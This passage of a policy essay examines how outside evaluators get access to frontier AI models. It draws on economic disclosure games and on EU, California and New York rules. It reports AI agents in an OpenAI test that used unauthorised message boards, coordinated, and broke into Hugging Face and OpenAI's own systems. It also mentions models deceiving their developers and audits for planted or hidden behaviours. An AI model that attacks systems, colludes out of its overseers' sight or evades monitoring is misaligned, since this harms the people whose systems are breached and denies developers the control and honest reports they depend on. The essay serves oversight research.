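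There are also few evaluators. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, said that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their career. If regulators demanded outside tests of every major release, they might not find enough qualified people to do them, however much access the companies gave.

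Money affects what a test finds because models often do better when they can work for longer. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, for each simulated attack. The model was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. An evaluator with a tenth of the budget would have reported weaker performance. METR does not pay for all the computing power it uses on AI companies' products, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

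The AuditBench experiment gives an idea of how much an auditor's skill matters. An agent that could make a model continue plain text succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than one with ordinary chat, and in two thirds of its runs it did not use the technique at all. When a second AI model wrote varied prompts for the same technique, success rose to 58%, although the agent's access to the target model had not changed. The best white-box tools produced a smaller improvement, so auditors who use their access badly might benefit more from training and better tools than from deeper access to the model.

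The experiment does not show that developers' staff are more skilled than outsiders, and some of what the staff learn can reach outsiders. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of test conversations at once and found seven of ten behaviours researchers had planted. Anthropic released an open-source version of a second agent, which builds evaluations, along with materials for its other agents. Sheshadri and colleagues published their 56 models, so outsiders can practise on them.

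Auditors may also misread what they see inside a model. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI auditor received evidence from a model's internals. The auditor used the evidence, but its reports did not improve overall, and it tied its claims less firmly to their sources. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the evidence, the auditor could still write a plausible report. Human experts might do better, but a regulator that gets white-box access without people who can interpret the evidence could become more confident without being better informed.

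Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide and put the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had seriously deceived them. The researchers judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a developer could not provide them today simply by giving auditors access.

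### What governments know that developers do not

Developers may know less than the government about some dangers. Much of the knowledge needed to design a nuclear weapon is secret, so a company may be unable to tell whether its model's answer to a question about weapon design is right, and a right answer is much more dangerous than a wrong one. Government weapons scientists can judge whether an answer is right, but they need access to the model to see its answers.

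In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, on a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency knew more than Anthropic about which details were dangerous, but Anthropic controlled access to the model, so neither could produce the evidence alone. Students and engineers often ask about reactors, and a company that did not know which details mattered would have to block too many harmless questions or let too many dangerous ones through.

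Officials cannot easily share this knowledge, because telling a company exactly why an answer was dangerous would give away part of the secret. They can give a verdict or describe general warning signs instead, but then the company and anyone who later reads its safety evidence have to trust a judgment they cannot check.

The government's advantage is probably smaller in biology, where researchers publish much of the relevant science. Intelligence agencies may still know more than a company about which groups are trying to make a weapon and what is holding them back.

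Secret knowledge may not reach the regulator either. In Europe, nuclear secrets belong to national governments, not to the EU AI Office. Like the developer, a civilian regulator without security clearance could be able to read the model's answer but unable to tell whether it is correct.

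## How control over testing shapes the evidence

A regulator that cannot test a model depends on what the developer finds and reports. Since about 1980, economists have studied this kind of dependence using *games*, simplified situations in which each side does what serves it best and expects the other to do the same. In these games, a duty to disclose works well when the developer already has a result. But if the developer can choose whether to test, the duty can leave the regulator with less evidence than it would have had otherwise.

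### When the regulator knows that results exist

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modeled a salesman who has data about a product and a buyer who decides how much to buy. The salesman can withhold data or describe it as vaguely as he likes, but he cannot lie. Milgrom meant the model to cover regulated firms and their regulators too. He found that the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

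Suppose every AI model has a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), all four grades are equally common, and each developer knows its own model's grade. The regulator restricts a model less when it expects a higher grade. If a developer says nothing, the regulator assumes its model has the average grade of all models whose developers say nothing.

| Grades still silent | Average grade of the silent group | Who gains by disclosing |
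|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5 | Developers with grades 4 and 3 |
| 2, 1 | 1.5 | Developers with grade 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Once the developers with the two best grades have disclosed them, the regulator expects lower grades from those who stay silent, so the developers with grade 2 disclose as well. Only the developers of the worst models then remain silent, and the regulator can infer their grade. Economists call this process *unravelling*. Through it, the regulator learns every grade without a law that requires disclosure.

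Unravelling only works if the regulator knows that the developer has a result. In Milgrom's game, the buyer can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know." A regulator could check this for tests it ordered or tests an external evaluator ran and told it about, but not for a developer's internal tests, because outsiders rarely have a list of them.

The rule against lying is more realistic, because a company that falsified results would risk prosecution and its employees could expose it. But a regulator without access to the model would struggle to detect a false result.

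Disclosure also has to be cheap. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, covers a version of the game in which disclosing a result costs c. Suppose that safety runs from 0 to 1 and that models are spread evenly along this scale. Developers below some cut-off T stay silent, so the silent models average T/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

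T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c

If disclosing results harms a developer by 0.1, the worst fifth of developers hide theirs even though everyone knows they have them. A frontier developer might suffer such harm because a published result helps its rivals or shows attackers where the model is weak. A confidential report to the regulator would avoid much of that harm, so the regulator could reasonably be more suspicious of a developer that refused to make one.

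Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports his best results, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer can infer this because he knows how many results there are. If a developer's scores fell at random between 0 and 1, its fifth-best score would average about 0.55 after ten tests and 0.90 after fifty. Five scores above 0.9 would therefore be impressive after ten tests but ordinary after fifty. Milgrom leaves open what happens when the buyer does not know the number of results, and readers of system cards usually don't know it.

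### When the developer may have no results

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price but not change its future earnings. Dye's answer, as Smith explains it, is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

Suppose again that safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A developer has no test results with probability p, and it cannot prove that it has none. Developers with results below a cut-off T hide them. The silent group then contains untested models, which average 1/2, and models with hidden results, which average T/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well by disclosing T or by being treated as an average member of the silent group:

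T = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p) × T]

The bottom line is the share of all developers that stay silent, and the top line adds up the safety of their models. Rearranging gives (1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, and the positive solution is

T = √p / (1 + √p)

When p is 0.25, the cut-off is one third. Of every 100 developers, 25 have no results, 25 have results below one third and hide them, and 50 have higher results and disclose them. The regulator treats all 50 silent developers as if their models scored one third. This overrates the models with hidden results, which average one sixth, and underrates the untested models, which average one half.

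| Chance that a developer has no results (p) | Cut-off (T) | Share of all developers that hide results | Share of silent developers that are hiding results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% | 5% |

Even when only one developer in 100 has no test results, nine others can hide theirs by appearing to have none. As more developers lack results, the share that hides them rises to a peak of 25%, then falls only because fewer developers have anything to hide. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) describes the same effect from the regulator's side: the more likely it is that someone has information, the more their silence suggests concealment.

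Dye's game fits frontier AI well in one respect, because developers often lack test results and outsiders find it believable when they say so. This made Google's early silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro ambiguous, so Hay and Spier's inference from a missing videotape would have failed.

A regulator could require developers to register every test when they begin it. It would then know which developers had results and could treat their silence as a sign of bad ones, so unravelling would start again among them. Developers could still hide some bad results, because a silent developer might only have an inconclusive test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, which buyers cannot distinguish from inconclusive ones. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol gave three very different figures,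 so a developer could believably claim that a registered test was inconclusive.

Dye's game fits less well in its assumption that developers always hide bad news when they can. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and do so more than games of this kind can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra is hard to explain if the company discloses only what makes its model look safe.

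Under affirmative safety, the regulator refuses permission to every developer that reports no results, whatever the reason, so a developer gains nothing by hiding a bad result. But in the example with p at 0.25, the rule also stops the 25 developers that have no results to report, whose models are as safe as the average. This is reasonable only if those developers could have run an informative test.

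### When the developer decides whether to test

In Dye's game, chance determines who has results, but a real developer can often choose whether to have them, and a disclosure rule affects that choice. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing what he learns or by not learning anything.

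Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, studied owners who decide whether to investigate an asset before selling it. According to Harvard Law School's summary, an owner who may keep quiet investigates too much, because he can use good news to raise the price and withhold bad news. An owner who must disclose everything investigates only if he expects the findings to add more to the asset's value than the investigation costs. Shavell therefore favours mandatory disclosure for sellers, since the investigations it discourages are not worth their cost in his model.

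The effect can be strong. Suppose safety is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, a test costs 0.1 and reveals safety exactly, and the regulator cannot see which developers have tested their models.

If the law requires developers to disclose every result, a developer that reports no results must not have tested its model, so the regulator gives the model the average of 0.5. A developer that tests can also expect 0.5 but has to pay 0.1 for the test, so no developer tests.

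Now suppose developers may hide results. If nobody tested, a silent developer would still earn 0.5. A developer that tested its model, disclosed any result above 0.5 and hid the rest would earn 0.625 on average. This gain of 0.125 exceeds the 0.1 cost of testing, so the developer tests. As more developers do the same, the regulator becomes more suspicious of silence, which makes testing more attractive. In the end every developer tests, and the results unravel as in Milgrom's game.

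Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call this relationship paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." In the example, developers would even prefer mandatory disclosure. They would keep 0.5 on average under it, but only 0.4 if they were free to hide results, because then they would all pay for tests.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find the same conflict for dangerous products. Consumers benefit if firms must disclose what they know, but firms learn more about the risks when disclosure is voluntary, and the second effect can outweigh the first. According to their 2006 draft, this also holds when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, mandatory and voluntary disclosure work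 equally well. That result depends on the firm being able to pay, but the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns.

Shavell's case for relying on disclosure alone is weak for frontier AI. A homeowner who finds and repairs a leak gets a better price for the house, so he has a reason to look for it. Discovering that a model could help someone build a weapon protects strangers, who pay the developer nothing for it. The test may benefit society far more than it costs to run and still lose the company money. A duty to disclose must therefore come with a duty to test whenever a useful test exists and the developer has no reason of its own to run it.

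Developers have commercial reasons to run some tests. Customers pay for a model that writes good software, so a company will measure that ability even if no law requires it. Customers pay much less to know whether the model would deceive its operators. A legal duty to test is most useful for dangers that companies have little commercial reason to test for, though it achieves little if the available tests cannot detect them.

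Developers may also suspect what a test will show before they run it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reports that mandatory disclosure gives the best outcome when seller and buyer start out equally ignorant, but not when the seller starts out better informed. Under certain conditions, letting the better-informed seller stay silent is the better rule. A developer whose staff have used a model for months probably does know more at the start. If developers had to disclose test results but did not have to test, those with the worst suspicions would have the strongest reason not to test.

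### When the developer designs the test

Even if a law required developers to test their models and disclose every result, a developer could still influence the outcome by designing the test. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how large this kind of influence can be in their 2011 theory of *Bayesian persuasion*. In their model, neither side knows the answer in advance, the designer reports every result truthfully, and the other side knows exactly how the test works. In their example, a prosecutor designs an investigation that leads a judge to convict 60% of defendants, although the judge knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

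Suppose that 70% of models are safe and that a regulator approves a model only if it is at least 90% confident that the model is safe. Without a test, it approves none. A perfect test would lead it to approve the 70% that are safe. The developer can do better with a test that passes every safe model and also a share m of the unsafe ones. It makes m as large as it can while keeping the regulator's confidence in a passing model at 90%:

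0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3m) = 0.9, which gives m ≈ 0.259

| | Models approved | Unsafe models approved | Confidence that an approved model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | None | None | – |
| Perfect test | 70% | None | 100% |
| Developer's best test | 77.8% | 25.9% of them | 90% |

The developer can get at most 77.8% of models approved. Above that, more than one in ten passing models would be unsafe, and the regulator would stop trusting the test. At that limit, more than a quarter of the unsafe models reach the market, even though the regulator is right to be 90% confident in each approval and nobody has lied to it or hidden anything.

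The developer's test may also be worth nothing to the regulator. Suppose the regulator chose the 90% threshold because one unsafe release does nine times as much harm as a safe release does good. Out of 1,000 models, the regulator approves 700 safe ones and about 78 unsafe ones. The harm from the 78 cancels out the benefit of the 700, so the public is no better off than if the regulator had banned every model. With a perfect test, the public would have kept the full benefit of the 700 safe models.

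With a stricter threshold, the developer can get fewer unsafe models approved. The share of models it can get approved is 0.7 divided by the required confidence, so a threshold of 99% reduces approvals to 70.7% and lets through only 2.4% of the unsafe models. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, reach a similar conclusion about sellers who choose a test without knowing their product's quality and can hide the result. They expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate in such markets, and find that a social planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard for a pass.

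A developer could produce a test that misses a quarter of unsafe models without doing anything improper. It could have innocent reasons to allow a few days for testing instead of a few weeks, to use ordinary prompts instead of retraining the model, or to choose tasks that dangerous models sometimes fail.

But no developer could tune a test as precisely as the game allows, because nobody knows what share of unsafe frontier models a given test misses. This ignorance limits how well a developer could exploit the design, but it is also dangerous for the regulator, which in the game always knows how much to trust a pass. A regulator that wrongly believed the developer's test was perfect would be 100% confident that a passing model was safe when it should be only 90% confident.

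The game also assumes that the developer cares only about approval. A developer that wanted to avoid a disaster would prefer a test that found the unsafe models, and some of the staff who design tests at frontier developers surely want such a test. Their employer still gains from each approval, so the regulator has a reason to choose the test itself, or have an external evaluator do so, even if it trusts those staff. More disclosure would not help in this game, because the developer already discloses everything.

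### When the applicant pays for the research

Testing usually happens in stages, and each stage costs money. Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani analysed this kind of testing in 2019, with drug approval as their main application. In their model, a company pays for research and wants approval whether or not its product is good. The company and the regulator both see the evidence as it comes in. The company stops testing when the evidence is just strong enough for approval, or gives up when its chances no longer justify the cost of continuing.

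New evidence can raise or lower confidence, but on average it leaves confidence where it started. If confidence starts at q, the company gives up at s, and the regulator approves at S, then the chance of approval is

(q − s) / (S − s)

With q at 70% and S at 90%, a company that never gives up early (s = 0) wins approval for 77.8% of its models, the same share as with the best single test. If research is expensive enough that the company gives up when confidence falls to 30%, it wins approval for 66.7%. In that case, of every 100 models, the regulator approves about 67, of which about seven are unsafe, and the company abandons about 33, of which ten are safe.

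Raising the standard for approval reduces unsafe approvals. It also makes research take longer and less likely to pay off, so companies give up sooner and abandon more safe products. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that giving the company authority over the process can be best for society if research is expensive enough.

That argument for company control is fairly weak for frontier AI, at least where a test already exists. Each attempt on the UK institute's simulated company network cost very little compared with the revenue from a frontier model. Building the network took months, so the argument is stronger for new tests. The assumption that the company and the regulator both see the evidence as it arrives is also false for closed models, unless the regulator has someone inside the company.

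### Staged testing when the two sides disagree

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its game, neither the developer nor the regulator knows how much harm a model will do. The developer is more optimistic than society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. The developer can first release the model to a limited group of users, which the paper calls *beta testing*, and what happens to them may reveal how harmful the model is.

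To illustrate the game with invented numbers, suppose a million people might use a model and each would gain 10 from it. The harm each person's use does to everyone else is either 5 or 25, with equal probability. The expected harm of 15 exceeds the gain of 10, so releasing the model to everybody would be a mistake on present knowledge. A developer that bears none of the harm would release it anyway, because it can charge each user up to 10.

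Testing is worthwhile because the harm might turn out to be only 5, in which case a full release would bring a net gain of 5 per person. Half the time it will not, so the expected gain from knowing is 2.5 per person. Meanwhile, each test user costs society an expected 5. Guerreiro and colleagues calculate the best number of test users as

κ × (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

Here N is the population, κ is the number of test users needed to be certain of learning how harmful the model is, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning this grows with the number of test users. Λ is the expected gain from knowing divided by the loss per test user, and it equals 0.5 here if the test period and the later period count equally. If κ is 500,000 and α is 0.5, the regulator should allow 125,000 test users, which gives it a 50% chance of learning how harmful the model is. If it doesn't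 find out, it keeps the model off the market.

Making the developer pay for the harm afterwards would not achieve this. An optimistic developer, sure the harm would be 5, would expect to earn 10 and pay 5 per user, and would release the model to everyone immediately. Limited liability makes the problem worse. If damages could not exceed the developer's revenue of 10 per user, even a developer that shared society's beliefs would expect to pay only 7.5, the average of 5 and 10, and would still release the model.

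An upfront tax based on the harm the regulator expects would stop the immediate release. But an optimistic developer would still test on too many people, because it expects the test to go well and lead to a full release. The regulator could adjust the tax if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but a developer would pay less tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators cap the number of test users, look at the results, and then either approve the model or withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because any developer more optimistic than society would want to test on more than the 125,000 people allowed, and so will test on exactly that number.

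This recommendation is for a regulator and a developer who both need to learn. Guerreiro and colleagues say that extracting hidden information from the developer is not the main problem in their game. They expect liability for actual harm to work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the risks. They think the American reliance on lawsuits fits that case, while Europe's use of bans and supervised trials fits the case in which the two sides disagree. An earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) cites Callander and Li's finding that regulators get less reliable information from well-informed firms when those firms face more competition.

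Some of the game's assumptions fit frontier AI. Experts disagree sharply about the risks, and developers sometimes limit a release in order to learn. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, as an example, and say that when they first presented their work, many people thought such behaviour implausible.

Harm grows with the number of users for some dangers, such as fraud, but not for others. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, when the model had no outside users, so a cap on users would not have prevented the attack. Trials are also poor at revealing rare disasters. If 125,000 people each used a model once without incident, the rate of serious incidents could still be about 1 in 40,000 uses.

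The regulator must also be able to reverse a release, which it cannot do once a developer has published a model's weights. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a case in which only the first period matters, and conclude that the regulator should allow a model if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise. But a developer could run a trial on its own servers before publishing the weights, so the regulator could wait for the results before deciding.

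For closed models, the most important assumption is that everyone sees the trial's results. A developer that runs the trial on its own servers and decides what to record could hide a bad result, as in Dye's game, or choose measurements that miss much of the harm, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's. A cap on users would not solve either problem. The regulator, or an evaluator working for it, would have to choose at least some of the measurements and read the records directly.

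## The terms on which outsiders get access

An evaluator can choose the measurements and read the records only if the law or the developer grants access. European law can force a developer to give officials access to a model, while the laws of California and New York mainly require reports. Most of the deeper access outsiders have had came from private agreements whose terms the developers helped write.

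### What the law can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, two powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and other information from the developer. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For that evaluation it can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

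Article 92 of the EU AI Act remedies an access asymmetry, because the Commission can use it to get a result that nobody has yet. The Commission can use it only if the company's documents have proved insufficient for checking compliance, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to matter across the EU, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The article doesn't name weights or activations, so a company could dispute whether white-box access is "appropriate".

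The Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the more detailed Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they searched for evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field has only a few dozen organisations. Once the model is on the market, the companies also give evaluators free access to its most capable version, its reasoning text and a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to sue evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

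California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to disclose what they already know, and gives outsiders no right to test models. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which regulators would otherwise struggle to learn about.

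Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it. That deadline would have roughly halved OpenAI's 29 days of silence about the Medicare breach if the breach had counted as such an incident. It may not have, because the law counts losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, though it also counts some cases of a model deceiving its own developer.

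New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the evaluators themselves. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify models, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits over injuries. Developers would have had an incentive to give certifiers access, but would not have been required to. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but would not have required developers to give any auditor access.

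| | Must the developer report what it knows? | Must it test? | Must it let others test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, on request, and serious incidents in any case | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, if the Commission opens an evaluation |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Yes | As far as its own framework commits it to | No |
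| New York RAISE Act | Yes | As far as its own framework commits it to | No |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Only to get a certificate | Only to get a certificate | Only to get a certificate |
| California AB 1405 | No | No | No |

A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce records that no reporting law covers. The state would receive them months after the incidents, and would get only existing records, not new tests.

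In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures. Reuters notes that the one-page accord does not say how the reviews should work. That left developers and evaluators to settle the details between themselves.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows in unusual detail what a negotiated agreement can give an evaluator. Two METR staff and one Redwood Research researcher went into OpenAI's offices in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access as well as the findings.

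The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to fix the problem. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into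 either.

Nearly all of the seven questions were about the agents, while many of the excluded topics were about the company. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely run such tests again would have wanted to know about the excluded topics at least as much.

OpenAI was generous within those limits. It gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. It also switched off the cybersecurity filters that had been hindering the analysis. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free use of its models, but METR took no fee.

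The investigators were due to spend two days on site and got six only because OpenAI invited them back twice. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, so they couldn't use them to work out how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set.

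The larger set let the investigators check how complete their evidence was. They looked for the agent behind each of 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity. They also corrected a basic mistake on the third visit, when they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one organising hundreds of others. OpenAI could have kept to the original two days without breaking any promise, but the public report would have been much weaker.

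The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were complete as supplied, and the investigators saw no sign that it had removed anything, but they could not check this in its systems.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read. To cover it all in six days, each of the three would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that nobody caught for some time.

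Those agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 122 of the transcripts in the larger set came from Sol itself. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents' biases probably influenced their impressions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats the reliance on AI agents as a sign that the study was incomplete. That is fair, but OpenAI's terms were only partly responsible, since OpenAI's own staff could not have read all the material in six days either.

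OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name. According to the report, nothing else important to its conclusions is missing.

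The investigators also put less visible pressure on themselves. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and they admit they worried that a harsh report might stop companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this worry affected some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Even a contract that gave OpenAI no right to redact would have left the worry in place, but a law requiring companies to admit investigators would have removed most of it.

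### From the September pledges to contracts

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

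Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic had changed its position with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic said the claim did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say if it had made major cuts.

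Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators would see and how they would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it could approve or block the first report written under a pledge to give up editorial control. Anthropic's explanation is that new firms need time to learn how its models work. This might justify comments on a draft but is a weak reason for a veto, since Anthropic could publicly correct a mistaken report.

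OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research and METR already had long experience of testing OpenAI's models. Transluce is a research lab that studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire sells tools for examining models' internals. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's announcement, and thezvi quotes Apollo's.

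| | What it examines | What it can see | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and versions from training, training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff | Six people for four months | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
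| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed. A second study, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not given in OpenAI's announcement | OpenAI's general terms: METR publishes independently and OpenAI may remove confidential information |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are and what they leave out | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, researchers | Six weeks, with a further eight or so intended for early 2027 | No public results about models used only internally |
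| Goodfire | Unwanted behaviour during training, seen from the model's internals | Model internals | Not given in OpenAI's announcement | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published along the way |

Apollo is getting much more access than METR and Redwood had in August. If its six people work full time for four months, they will spend a combined total of about 500 working days at OpenAI, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation.

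The four organisations do rather different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own testing from those that apply independent methods. Transluce mostly checks the developer's testing, while METR's work is mostly independent, since it can decide what to look for within the run that OpenAI chose. Goodfire's work is closer to helping a customer debug its product, and thezvi's description of it as contract work seems about right.

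According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays a report in The Information, OpenAI also discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's managers thought the firm would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. A firm hoping to sell to OpenAI has an obvious reason to be tactful about it, though that doesn't make Goodfire's findings wrong.

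Assessors can speak to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and can ask to speak to others. These conversations are off the record. An assessor who learns something in one can ask OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, the assessor can publicly report the refusal. Apollo can also publish the information if it establishes it independently.

Readers can learn more from a published refusal than from ordinary silence, because they know that OpenAI was asked about something definite. Similarly, in Milgrom's game, a buyer can draw conclusions from a seller's refusal once he knows that the seller has something to disclose. How much readers could infer would depend on how closely the assessor could describe the statement that OpenAI would not confirm.

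Disagreements go first to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted reports and can talk to assessors in private. It is part of OpenAI's own governance, although OpenAI calls it independent and it may well be independent of the managers whose work the assessors examine. The announced procedure includes no appeal to an outside body.

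### Whether this is the access of an employee

Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the Nightingale research group, told NPR that the agreements' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Her count fits OpenAI's announcement, which lists conversations with researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR or Goodfire.

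thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He also notices that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He is still glad that they exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Apollo also defends the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

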